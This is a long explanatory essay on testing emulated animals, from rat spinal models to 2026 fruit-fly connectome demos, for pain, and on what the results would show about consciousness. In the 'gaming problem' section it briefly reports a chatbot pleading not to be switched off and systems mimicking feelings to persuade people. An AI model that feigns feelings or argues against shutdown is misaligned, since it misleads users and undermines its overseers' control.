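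Inhibition failed sooner in this model than expected from the table because open channels let some of the excitatory current leak away but also let the neuron's voltage recover faster after each spike. These two effects roughly cancel out once the input is strong enough to keep the neuron firing.

In the model, raising the inhibitory input from 0.5 to 1.2 times the excitatory input made up for the loss at −60 mV and restored normal control. At −55 mV, even an inhibitory input twice the excitatory input was not enough, and at −50 mV extra inhibition only increased the firing. The painkiller test described earlier uses a simulated sedative that strengthens inhibition. If an emulation's chloride balance were badly disturbed, the sedative might make it more sensitive to touch.

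### Recordings from injured rats

Keller, Beggs and colleagues (2007), in *Transformation of the output of spinal lamina I neurons after nerve injury*, looked for these changes in living rats. They recorded from lamina I neurons that send signals to the brain, in 38 control rats and 12 rats with a nerve injury, all under anaesthetic. In control rats, 21% of the neurons responded to a brush or a touch, compared with 58% in injured rats. The average response to a pinch was 10.1 spikes per second in control rats and 22.1 in injured rats.

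After the pinch ended, all the recorded neurons in the injured rats kept firing, for an average of 161 seconds. In control rats, only 38% kept firing, for an average of 33 seconds. In the injured rats, six of the eight neurons recorded for long enough also fired in bursts when nobody was touching the animal. Such bursts could cause ongoing pain.

Keller and colleagues then applied stimulated microglia to the spinal cords of uninjured rats. Four neurons that had responded only to pinching began responding to touch within two to three hours. A drug that blocks chloride transport had a similar effect on two more. These groups are very small, but the treatments acted directly on the cord, so a change in the skin or the nerve can't explain the results.

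### Male and female mice

Most of this work used male animals. Sorge, Mapplebeck and colleagues (2015) found in *Different immune cells mediate mechanical pain hypersensitivity in male and female mice* that both sexes became equally sensitive to touch after an injury, but the sensitivity depended on microglia only in males. Minocycline, an antibiotic that suppresses microglia, relieved males but not females. It did not work in castrated males, but it did in females given testosterone. Females probably relied on T cells instead, though they seem to have been able to use microglia too, since blocking microglia relieved females that had no T cells or B cells.

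Recent reviews broadly support this difference. *Sexually Dimorphic Neuroimmune Pathways in Chronic Pain* (2026) reports that a week after a nerve injury, T cells made up 8.2% of the immune cells in females' spinal cords and 2.1% in males'. *Sex-Specific Mechanisms of Central Sensitization* reports that females' microglia become just as active as males' after an injury. Another 2026 review, *Chronic Pain*, offers a partial explanation. Regulatory T cells restrain microglia in female mice, and when researchers removed those T cells, treatments aimed at microglia worked in females as well.

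The sex difference does not hold for every kind of pain. *Disentangling sex-specific mechanisms in neuropathic and nociplastic chronic pain* reports that in bone cancer pain, microglia seem to be critical in both sexes, and T cells contribute more in males. *Incision-triggered neuroimmune remodeling of nociceptor ion channels*, published in October 2026, cautions against using the rodent findings to draw a simple division between men and women with pain after surgery.

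### Drugs aimed at glia

Trials of drugs that suppress microglia have been disappointing, though such drugs should relieve neuropathic pain in people if microglia maintain it. Propentofylline, which dampens glial activity and relieves nerve-injury pain in rodents, did not reduce lasting pain after shingles in a trial Russell Landry and colleagues reported in 2012. In a small 2015 trial, ibudilast, which also acts on glia, showed no benefit in people with headaches from overusing painkillers.

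The drugs may have suppressed human microglia too little or too late. A trial that combines men and women could also miss a benefit that only men receive. Microglia may also matter less in people than in rats. *Neuroimmune regulation of visceral pain*, a review from August 2026, still describes the human evidence as limited. The microglial pathway is therefore a good guide to what an emulated male rat needs, but a much less certain one for a macaque.

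### Glia in emulation projects

Zanichelli and colleagues say that a faithful emulation might need to include glia and ion concentrations, and that the importance of glia is poorly understood. They focus on electrical activity, connections and the molecules that distinguish cell types. The highest level on their scale for cell types "possibly" includes some non-neuronal cells. Their 90% threshold for a whole-brain model counts only neurons, so a model could qualify without any microglia.

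Existing models that combine neurons and glia mostly cover astrocytes. In 2021, the Blue Brain Project published a digital reconstruction of a patch of rat cortex that included astrocytes and blood vessels. Such a model would still lack microglia, the source of BDNF in male rats. It is unclear whether anyone has connected simulated microglia to a detailed model of the dorsal horn.

A modeller may not need to simulate each microglial cell. A rule could instead lower KCC2 gradually after a nerve injury, at a rate measured in living rats. As with the formalin schedule, the timing of the emulated rat's sensitivity to touch would then reflect only the modeller's choice. The rat's later behaviour could still be informative, because the rule would not specify how the rat's circuits respond to the weaker inhibition.

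The rule would not work in models that represent each inhibitory synapse as a fixed negative number, such as the fly model by Shiu and colleagues. With 15 mM of chloride inside the neuron, an inhibitory synapse pulls the voltage towards −58 mV. This raises the voltage of a neuron resting at −65 mV but lowers it in a neuron at −52 mV that is about to fire. A fixed number cannot represent both effects, so the model needs neurons with a chloride reversal potential.

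### Injuring an emulation that has only neurons

Suppose a researcher injures a nerve in an embodied emulation of a male rat that has a spinal cord but no glia. Three weeks later, the emulation's von Frey threshold is still 15 g, although a living rat's would probably have fallen below 4 g. This result is uninformative about chronic pain because the emulation has no microglia to release BDNF. Its normal responses to heat and pinching would not have revealed the problem, since blocking P2X4 receptors in uninjured animals does not affect their acute pain behaviour either.

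An emulation without glia could still have lasting pain for other reasons. A damaged nerve can keep firing, and connections in the spinal cord can strengthen with use. Inflammatory pain may not depend on microglia. *Sensory neuronal P2RX4 receptors controls BDNF signaling in inflammatory pain* reports less KCC2 in the dorsal horn a day after researchers inflamed an animal's paw, but little sign of active microglia. The BDNF appears to come from the sensory neurons, which an emulation would include. The modeller would still have to supply the chemical signals from the inflamed tissue.

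Tests for lasting sensitivity after a nerve injury work in an embodied emulation if modellers add the missing cells or a measured rule for their effects. The right cells depend on the animal's sex. An emulated female mouse given the male mechanism might become sensitive to touch at the right time but for the wrong reason. Simulated minocycline would reveal the error, because it would reduce the emulation's sensitivity but not a living female's. The female mechanism is harder to model because many of the T cells arrive from the blood, and a map of the nervous system doesn't include their source.

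### Copying an animal that is already in pain

An emulation could also start out in chronic pain if researchers copied it from an animal with chronic pain. A connectome might record synapses that grew or disappeared after the injury, but it would not record chloride levels. The chemicals that preserve the tissue for scanning destroy the living cell's ion balance, and electron microscopy shows few of the molecules that control that balance.

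Expansion microscopy swells tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it can preserve labels on particular proteins. A scan with labelled KCC2 would show which neurons had lost the pump, and the modeller could estimate their chloride levels from recordings of similar neurons in living tissue. This method could still miss part of the change, because *Targeting Spinal Dorsal Horn Sensitisation in Chronic Pain* reports that KCC2 can lose function as well as decline in amount.

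Giving every neuron a healthy 6 mM of chloride would unintentionally remove this part of the animal's condition from the emulation. If the modeller correctly set the affected neurons to 15 mM, the emulation might be sensitive to touch from the start.

That sensitivity could also last longer than it would in the original animal. In living male rats, the sensitivity depends on continuing signals from microglia, so a drug that blocks the microglia's P2X4 receptors can reverse it. Such a drug would have nothing to act on in an emulation with fixed chloride levels and no microglia. If the emulation can feel pain, it could stay in pain for as long as it runs.

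A brain-only emulation would leave out the lamina I neurons in the spinal cord, but it might retain changes that chronic pain had caused in the brain. It would also include the part of the brainstem that processes pain from the face, so if the donor had a facial nerve injury, the emulation could reproduce the disturbed chloride balance there.

To test whether the raised chloride copied from the animal causes the sensitivity, researchers could run two copies of an embodied emulation from the same saved state and reset chloride in the affected neurons to 6 mM in one. If it does, the von Frey threshold should rise in that copy and stay low in the other, as experiments restoring KCC2 in injured animals suggest.

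## The simulated fruit flies of 2026

Models of the fruit fly exist, although nobody has built a mouse or macaque emulation that could be given these tests. Since the summer of 2026, anyone has been able to download the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, and hobbyists have used it to play Doom, trade bitcoin and parallel park a car. Some of the games include gunfire or attacks on the fly, and some people online have called this torture. Whether a pain test is informative in these models depends on what the developer built around the fly's wiring.

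### Philip Shiu's brain model

Several of the 2026 projects use the model of a female fly's brain that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Its simple neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, but they also gradually lose the charge they have collected, so modellers call them leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold, resting voltage and timing. The effect of one neuron on another is

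effect = ± number of synapses × w

where the sign is plus for an excitatory neuron and minus for an inhibitory one, and w is the one number that the team fitted by trial and error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each synapse changes a neuron's voltage by w = 0.25 mV and that a neuron fires when its voltage rises 8 mV above rest. An excitatory neuron with 40 synapses onto it adds 10 mV, so it fires. If an inhibitory neuron with 12 synapses onto it is also active, the total drops by 3 mV to 7 mV, and the neuron doesn't fire. But if real inhibitory synapses were only half as strong as the model assumes, the total would be 8.5 mV and the real neuron would fire. A connectome gives the number of synapses but not their strengths, so a pain pathway could be fully mapped and still carry no signal in the model.

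Shiu's team chose which sensory neurons to switch on and recorded the responses of other neurons in the brain, including some that move the mouthparts.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, released a video of a virtual fly that stretched its legs, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. According to Futurism, one of Eon's cofounders wrote that this was not "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology" but a copy of a biological brain. The Transmitter reports that Eon did use deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding it for good results, to connect the brain model to the body and make it imitate a walking fly.

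Both accounts could be partly right, because Eon may have trained only the link between the brain and the legs. The map it used doesn't include the nerve cord, so the company couldn't trace the neurons that move the legs. Cuarto Poder reports that Eon instead linked brain signals to movement patterns in NeuroMechFly, an existing model of the fly's body. The brain could influence when the fly walked, but the patterns determined how its legs moved.

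Cuarto Poder also reports that the system reproduces behaviour with 91% accuracy, and Futurism gives 95% for the 2024 model. The 91% figure matches the share of correct predictions from Shiu's brain model, so it doesn't mean that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time.

The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objected in The Transmitter that any random network could replace the brain in this arrangement. *The digital sphinx*, from Bing Brunton's team, tests much the same idea by connecting a fixed network based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body through trainable layers. The team used reinforcement learning to adjust those layers until the fly's legs reproduced recorded movements. A worm has no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. A limp in a fly like this could also come from training, as it does in virtual rats that copy limps from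 recordings.

### The map of a male fly

The male map, called MaleCNS, comes from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, the University of Cambridge and Google Research. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the data came out on 8 June and that the public noticed the map when the paper appeared in *Cell* on 3 September. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* reports 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. About 4.8% of the neurons belong to types found only in males, so a result from the male map may not hold for models based on the female brain.

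Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of the brain, both optic lobes and the nerve cord, and calls it the first of an entire insect central nervous system. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes another map that joins a fly's brain to its cord. Because the cord contains the neurons that move the legs and wings, a modeller can now follow a path from a sensory fibre in the leg, through the cord or the brain, and back to a leg muscle.

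The map is only a wiring diagram. Mineault lists what it leaves out, including how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes to cross, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت* adds hunger, hormones, age and past experience to the list.

Scheffer and Meinertzhagen's *A connectome is not enough* describes a connectome as a record of neurons and their chemical synapses. Some neurons also pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses, which are hard to see in the images used to map connectomes. The fly's fastest escape response depends on these electrical synapses. Two large neurons called giant fibres carry the jump command from the brain to the nerve cord, where much of the signal passes electrically to the leg's motor neurons. A simulated fly with only chemical synapses might not jump away from danger, however strongly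 its giant fibres fired.

### What the demonstrations did

The table shows who or what supplies each part of the best-documented projects.

| Project | What goes in | What the neural activity does | Where the movements come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's brain model | Pulses to sensory neurons that the researchers chose | The researchers read it from other neurons | None |
| Eon's fly | Signals from a virtual world | It influences which movement the body makes | Movement patterns in the body model |
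| DOOMFLY | The brightness and colour of each frame of Doom | It turns the character, moves it forward or fires its gun | The game |
| NeuroCraft Fly (Minecraft) | Six kinds of event, including an attack | Readouts that the developer chose select an action | Prepared movements |
| FlyJack (blackjack) | Card values, coded as smells | A trained readout decides whether to take a card | Scripted leg gestures |

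NeuroCraft Fly looks most like a pain test, because a player can hit the fly and watch what it does. But ASCII.jp's *マイクラのハエに“本物の脳”を再現* reports that the project doesn't reproduce natural physiology or behaviour. If the fly darts away when a player hits it, the developer has decided which neurons the blow excites, which neurons count as a decision to flee, and what fleeing looks like.

Some developers are open about these choices. The page for *FlyJack* lists the wiring as real, the leg gestures as scripted and the synapses as frozen. Each decision replays one of five simulations the developer ran in advance. *A real fly brain*, which runs in a web browser, joins the female brain map to a separate map of a nerve cord. The fly's legs step as it travels, but a shortcut in the program moves the body. When a user turns the shortcut off, the fly turns in place and covers almost no distance.

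Training can hide how little the wiring contributes. The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned one song and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* describes a more serious project, in which a network laid out like the female connectome made a simulated fly start walking, go straight and turn. Mineault says the connectome is beside the point in projects that train a network through it. That criticism is a little harsh for research on whether the wiring helps a network learn to walk, but it is fair for pain, for the same reason as with the copied limps.

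### How living flies respond to harm

A researcher testing a model fly for pain needs to know how a real fly would respond. The best-known response is in larvae, which roll sideways like a corkscrew when something hot or sharp touches them. Rolling can also throw off a parasitoid wasp trying to lay an egg in the larva. In 2003, Daniel Tracey and colleagues used this response to find a gene they named *painless*. Larvae with a faulty copy were much slower to roll away from a heated probe. All the models in the table are of adult flies, which have legs and don't roll, so a model's failure to roll would not be evidence about pain.

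Adult flies jump or fly away from a surface that is too hot. They also jump away from a dark shape that grows quickly, as the mice wearing goggles did. As with the rat's spinal cord, much of a fly's response to touch doesn't need a brain. A headless fly can stand, and if something touches its bristles, it sweeps a leg over the spot.

Flies can also become more sensitive after an injury. In 2019, Thang Khuong, Greg Neely and colleagues removed a leg from adult flies and let the wound heal. The flies then tried to escape from temperatures that uninjured flies tolerated. The injury had killed inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord, and keeping those neurons alive prevented the sensitivity. Rats with nerve injuries also lose inhibition, although they lose chloride control rather than the inhibitory cells.

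Flies also learn from harm. Since the 1970s, researchers have taught them to avoid a smell by pairing it with electric shocks. In 2011, Tyler Ofstad, Charles Zuker and Michael Reiser put flies on a hot floor surrounded by patterns on a screen, with one cool spot, and the flies learned to use the patterns to find the spot. UC San Diego reports that flies can also learn through trace conditioning, in which the animal has to remember a cue during a short gap between the cue and the punishment. A gentle puff of air during training made this memory fade sooner.

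### Does DOOMFLY learn to avoid being shot?

DOOMFLY is the only well-documented demonstration that combines a punishment signal with connections that change strength. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, Oklahoma, announced it on 6 September. The program turns each frame of the game into signals for 3,335 cells that detect brightness and 811 that detect colour. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine neurons. Playground.ru reports that this changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to the neuron MBON11.

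The design follows real biology fairly closely. MBON11 is an output neuron of the mushroom body, the fly's main centre for learning about smells. In a living fly, each smell activates its own small set of mushroom body cells, and activity in MBON11 makes the fly more likely to approach. PPL101 neurons respond to punishment. If they release dopamine while the fly smells something, the connections from the active cells to MBON11 weaken. That smell then excites MBON11 less, and the fly tends to avoid it. In 2009, Adam Claridge-Chang and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine neurons of this group in living flies, and the flies learned to avoid a smell although nothing had hurt them.

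So far, DOOMFLY doesn't seem to have learned. According to Playground.ru, Wormuth warns that there is no evidence that it survives longer with practice, and that an earlier version failed checks for conditioning. Infobae reports that the character still failed to survive after thousands of rounds. In Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, Wormuth says the fly has killed an enemy but probably hasn't learned that this is how to win. According to the article, killing an enemy triggers the dopamine signal, but Wormuth wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that damage triggers it. The choice of PPL101 fits the post better.

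One likely obstacle is that different moments in Doom look very similar. Suppose the sight of an enemy excites MBON11 through 100 equally strong connections, the sight of an empty corridor also excites it through 100, and being shot halves the strength of every connection active at the time. The table shows how MBON11's input changes after one shot, depending on how many connections the two sights share.

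| Shared connections (all figures invented) | Input from the enemy | Input from the corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| 90 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

With 20 shared connections, the fly could learn to avoid enemies, but with 90 it would learn to avoid almost everything it sees, which wouldn't help it against enemies. It would also have to react to an enemy before the shot lands, which requires something like trace conditioning. A rule that changes only the connections active at the moment of damage can't provide that.

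The pictures may not reach the memory circuit strongly enough. FlyJack uses smell because visual input never reached the central brain in its model. DOOMFLY uses a different map and might not have this problem, but Wormuth would need to check. The mushroom body may also be the wrong place for some of the learning, because Ofstad's flies needed part of another region, the ellipsoid body, to find the cool spot, but didn't need a working mushroom body. And if the neurons that steer the character receive little input from MBON11, a memory could form in the mushroom body without affecting the game.

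A simpler conditioning test would avoid most of these problems. The researcher would show one copy of the model two very different pictures and stimulate PPL101 only during the first. A second copy would get the same number of pulses, but between pictures. Both copies would then see the pictures without pulses. If only the first copy responded less to the picture paired with pulses, the model would have learned the link between the two.

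Even then, the researcher would have tested the fly's memory rather than its response to injury. DOOMFLY has no simulated wound and no active nociceptors, and the program stimulates the dopamine neurons directly when the health score falls. Wormuth's bitcoin-trading fly shows how arbitrary that link is, since a real fly has no nerve that responds to the price of bitcoin. Qubit reports that it stimulates 15 reward neurons when the fly makes money and two neurons for unpleasant stimuli when it loses some.

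### The earlier tests on a model fly

The next table applies the pain tests to two kinds of model. The first is a fly brain with fixed connections, such as Shiu's. The second is a model of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with simple neurons and no body. Eon's fly has the same limits as the first kind, except where noted.

| Test | Brain only | Brain and nerve cord |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or escape from heat | Only the brain's command to escape | By command readout, if someone identifies the heat-sensing fibres |
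| Facial expression | Unavailable, because flies have no facial muscles | Unavailable |
| Guarding and limping | Unavailable, and Eon's leg movements come from the body model | Guarding by command readout; limping if someone adds a body that the motor neurons control |
| Grooming a wound | By command readout for the head | By command readout for the whole body |
| Learned avoidance | Always zero without plasticity | Works if someone adds plasticity and usable senses |
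| Trade-offs | By command readout, for feeding | The same, or walking if someone adds a body |
| Painkillers | Works if someone adds a drug model and a receptor map | The same |
| Burrowing, nests and calls | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Stress hormones and heart rate | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Lasting sensitivity after injury | Unavailable, because the changes are in the cord | Works if someone adds a rule for losing inhibitory cells |

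The male map helps most with testing withdrawal. A researcher could stimulate the fibres that enter the cord from one leg and read the commands to that leg's muscles, then repeat the test with the brain disconnected, as in the experiments on spinal rats. The fibres must be ones that respond to harm in a living fly. If the researcher stimulated touch fibres instead, the leg might still move, but only as it would when something brushes against it.

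Shiu's model reproduces some of the circuits for cleaning the antennae, so a researcher could switch on sensory neurons in the head and see a command to groom there. A fly also cleans its antennae when they are dusty, so the command is evidence about harm, and can be called wound-directed grooming, only if it differs from the response to dust.

Researchers can already test a simple trade-off in Shiu's model, which predicts how pleasant and unpleasant tastes interact to control feeding. They could vary the sugar and bitter inputs together and fill in a table like the one for the mouse on the hot strip. But a bitter taste usually signals poison and doesn't itself injure the fly, and a trade-off made by a fixed circuit is more like the one made by the worm's three neurons than a bee's choice of feeder.

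Morphine would be a poor choice of painkiller, since insects seem to lack μ-opioid receptors. Researchers would need a drug that calms injured flies, and would have to find out which fly neurons it affects. They would also have to replace burrowing and nest building with fly behaviors, such as courting or sleeping, after checking that injury reduces those behaviors in living flies.

The lasting sensitivity that Khuong's team found may be easier to model than a rat's, because it arose when inhibitory neurons died, and a map of the nerve cord includes those neurons. A researcher could delete them in one copy of the model and check whether weaker heat signals then trigger the command to escape. This would test whether the rest of the circuit behaves as it does in living flies, but not whether an injury makes the model sensitive, because the researcher would have removed the cells by hand.

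### Torment and respect

Mineault wrote his post partly to calm people down. One Reddit user had described the virtual fly's treatment as torture, and Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly, virtual fly brains are not conscious, and nobody is tormenting one. His main evidence is that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. He says getting this loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

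A fly that repeatedly runs into a wall in Super Mario 64 isn't showing distress, because the developer decided what its neurons would sense and which of them would press the buttons. This is a strong reason not to take the videos at face value, but a weaker reason to say that the models feel nothing, since an animal cut off from its muscles could still be in pain. Whether a simulation can feel at all is a separate question. Qubit argues that nothing conscious suffers because a connectome is a map, not a recording of a working brain. The file people download is only a map, but the demonstrations also use it to simulate activity, so the argument has to cover the simulation too.

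In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), the writer Matt Webb agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. The demonstrations still make him uneasy, because the map came from a living animal and because he thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from something like it. He asks how people who don't respect a fly's connectome will treat one from a cat or a human baby. He thinks stopping the experiments would be absurd given how many flies scientists have already bred and killed, but he would like people to begin practising respect and gratitude in small ways.

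Webb's argument doesn't depend on whether the fly is in pain, so a negative pain test wouldn't refute it. It assumes that habits carry over from flies to other animals, but he offers no evidence for this, and people already treat flies and cats very differently. Still, small acts of respect take little effort, and the habits developers form now could matter if they later work with models of mammals.

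Al Bayan similarly points out that people chose to use the map to send the fly into battle instead of giving it a garden. But at least one person did build a garden, out of pity for the flies in the games. Qubit describes it as a "fly heaven" with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Whether a model fly would be better off there depends on how the developer connected it. If the model has no hunger and its connections never change, fruit and gunfire differ only as patterns of input.

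A developer who shares Webb's unease could avoid stimulating the punishment neurons in any model with fixed connections, because the simulated fly can't learn from the stimulation.

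## What a positive or negative result would show

Researchers developed pain indicators for animals that they already believed could feel. In those animals, a test helps show whether the animal is currently in pain. Anyone who uses the same test on an emulated animal also has to decide whether the emulation can feel anything, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about that. Their disagreement affects how much a grimace or a limp should count as evidence of pain.

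### The same effects and the same causes

The main argument for applying the tests to emulated animals starts with Isaac Newton's rule that we should, as far as possible, assign the same causes to the same effects. The philosopher Michael Tye applied the rule to animals in a 2017 book. Someone who burns a hand on a stove pulls it away, nurses it and avoids the stove afterwards, and pain causes at least some of this behavior. If a dog does the same after a burn, the simplest explanation is that the dog is in pain too. Tye allows that the inference fails if there is good reason to think the causes differ.

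We have good reason to discount signs of pain in most machines. A toy dog yelps when dropped because it contains a switch and a speaker. An emulation is a harder case because its makers try to copy the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. If modelled nociceptors excite a modelled brainstem and the emulated mouse then grimaces, its grimace has the same causes as a living mouse's, at the level of detail the modeller chose. This argument is much weaker for a model like Shiu's fly brain, which copies the wiring but gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

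Sandberg's principle of analogy, his rule for judging how people treat virtual animals, rests on the likeness between an emulated animal and a real one. According to Live Science, he also wrote that pinching an emulated mouse's tail comes from the same cruel impulse as pinching a real mouse's tail. That claim is about the person, so it could be true even if the emulated mouse feels nothing. The principle is a precaution rather than evidence. It applies before anyone runs a pain test, and it gives no guidance on how much a test result should count.

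The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the strongest tests of animal consciousness are also good tests of machine consciousness, provided that nobody built the machine to pass them. He compares a machine built for a test to an ad hoc hypothesis, which a scientist adjusts to fit a known result. A theory usually gains more support from predicting a new result than from fitting an old one. Similarly, passing a test is better evidence of consciousness if the machine's designers never considered the test than if they designed the machine around it.

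One of the tests Dung recommends comes from a 2021 experiment on people and rhesus macaques. A cue flashed on one side of a screen, and then a target appeared on the other side. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species learned to look the other way and found the target faster than after a cue that predicted nothing. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, they were slower than after the uninformative cue. The people reported seeing the long cues but not the short ones, so the opposite effects seem to distinguish conscious from unconscious sight.

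An emulated macaque with working vision could take this test, and a modeller is unlikely to produce both effects by accident. But the test concerns sight, and Dung says researchers still need to design machine tests for experiences that feel good or bad. A test also can't be more reliable in an emulation than in a living animal, and Dung (2022) acknowledges in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness* that it is unclear which proposed animal tests, if any, are valid.

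### Simulated rain

Sandberg's and Dung's arguments fit most easily with functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect each other and not on what they are made of. Computational functionalism is the stronger view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. If it is true, an ordinary computer could feel pain by running the right program.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues against this. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them are. His simplest argument is that simulating something usually doesn't produce it. A computer simulating a rainstorm doesn't get wet, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. If pain is like rain in this respect, an emulated mouse contains only a description of pain.

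Seth also gives reasons to think that life matters to feeling in particular. On his account, the brain constantly predicts signals from inside the body and uses these predictions to keep conditions such as temperature and blood pressure within the limits for survival. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad. Even single cells must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive. A computer doesn't have to rebuild itself, and nothing in it dies if an emulated mouse's simulated blood pressure collapses.

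Functionalists usually reply that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really does add numbers. Seth accepts this for processes that are themselves computations. The two sides disagree about whether pain is more like rain or addition, so neither example settles the question. A functionalist might add that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated animal standing in it. Seth answers that this assumes the simulated animal can feel, which is the point in dispute.

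Functionalists also imagine a surgeon replacing a mouse's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The mouse goes on grimacing and guarding its paw. It would be strange if its pain faded while its behaviour stayed the same, so they conclude that silicon can support pain. Seth cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion. If pain depends on living tissue, it would fade as the tissue disappeared, however strange that seems.

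Seth also doubts that anyone could make silicon neurons that perfectly replace biological ones. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would need to detect it almost everywhere. Some neurons may also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, which would tie their signals to their metabolism. The thought experiment is therefore a poor defence of today's models, whose neurons are far simpler than perfect replacements would be.

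Other critics take positions between these two. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) describes Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might depend on how the brain converts information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model would have to copy processes inside the neuron as well as the wiring. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, engineers might be able to build them into a machine. Dung argues in *Consciousness without biology* that future discoveries could give good reason to think that some silicon systems are conscious.

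If an emulated mouse grimaced after an injury, a functionalist who was satisfied that the model closely matched a real mouse would conclude that it was probably in pain. Seth could agree that the model is accurate and still deny that it feels anything. Adding a virtual body would not resolve this disagreement. A functionalist could accept that the body supplies whatever feedback pain requires, but Seth would regard it as no more alive than the virtual brain.

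Seth says his case may be "wrong altogether", and the functionalists have no proof either. Sandberg suggests in Live Science that people may need to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is in pain. But an accurate copy of a person's brain would say yes whichever view is right, because the same circuits would produce the same words.

### The gaming problem

Functionalists don't have to accept every grimace as evidence. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a "gaming problem" in an essay excerpted by York University's YFile (2023). Gaming happens when a system without feelings draws on human-generated data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it can feel, even if nobody intends to deceive. Their example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that pleaded not to be switched off. A person's plea is evidence of fear, but a chatbot's training data already contain such pleas,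 along with discussions of what would convince someone that a machine has feelings.

A system without feelings might still try to convince people that it has them, because seeming to have feelings could serve many other objectives, according to the essay quoted by LSE (2023). A companionship app, for instance, might keep more customers if they think it would miss them. The same objection applies to treating the results of the study by Keeling and colleagues, in which language models gave up points to avoid stated pain, as evidence of feelings.

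Animals mostly avoid this problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that researchers don't have to worry about whether a mouse knows what people find persuasive. The same is true of an emulated mouse if its circuits come from a mouse. Evolution and one mouse's life shaped the connections in its facial nucleus, and the Mouse Grimace Scale influenced neither of them.

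A controller trained on recordings of lame animals has no such advantage, because its training rewarded the limp. This isn't quite gaming as Birch and Andrews define it, since the recordings show animals rather than people, but it affects the evidence in the same way. We would expect the limp whether or not the controller feels anything.

Copied circuits can still lose their advantage, because the modeller must choose many numbers that a connectome doesn't specify. Suppose a modeller tries 500 settings for synapse strength in the brainstem and keeps the one that makes the injured mouse grimace most convincingly. Because the modeller selected that setting for the grimace it produces, the grimace can't be credited to the copied wiring alone. Dung's comparison with ad hoc hypotheses applies here even though nobody trained the model on photographs.

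A model's behaviour is better evidence that the model is right when it was fitted to one kind of data and tested on another. Medlock's team fitted their dorsal horn model to animals' responses to pressure, so the model's response to pressure is weak evidence. Its agreement with animal experiments on weakened inhibition is stronger evidence, because the team had not fitted it to those experiments. A modeller could fit an emulated mouse to recordings of withdrawal and sleep, fix every setting, and only then check whether the mouse grimaces. If several settings fit the recordings equally well, the modeller should report how many of them produce a grimace.

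### How far a result should move the odds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a grimace test is positive for 80% of mice in pain and 10% of mice not in pain. A positive result is then 80/10, or 8, times as likely in a mouse that is in pain as in one that is not, so it multiplies the odds of pain by 8. A negative result occurs in 20% of mice in pain and 90% of the others, so it divides the odds by 90/20, or 4.5.

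The final probability also depends on how likely pain seemed before the test. If the chance of pain was 10%, the odds were 1 to 9. A positive result raises the odds to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance, and a negative result lowers them to 1 to 40.5, or 2.4%.

| Chance of pain before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
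| 90% | 99% | 67% |

Two careful people can see the same test result and still disagree about whether an emulated animal feels pain, because they started with different expectations. Someone who thought pain very unlikely will still think so after one grimace, and someone who expected pain will still think it more likely than not after seeing a relaxed face.

These figures apply only if every step from injury to observer works. If the emulated mouse has no movable face and nobody reads its motor commands, the result is negative 100% of the time, whether or not the mouse is in pain. The likelihood ratio is then 100/100, or 1, so a negative result leaves the odds of pain unchanged.

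Researchers often won't be sure whether the chain works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fault in it keeps the face still. A negative result then occurs in 60% of cases with pain (half of 20% plus half of 100%) and in 95% of cases without it. It therefore divides the odds of pain by about 1.6 instead of 4.5, so a 50% chance of pain falls only to 39%. A positive result still multiplies the odds by 8, because the fault can't produce a grimace. Checking that the face can move, for example by stimulating the facial nucleus directly, would restore most of the value of a negative result.

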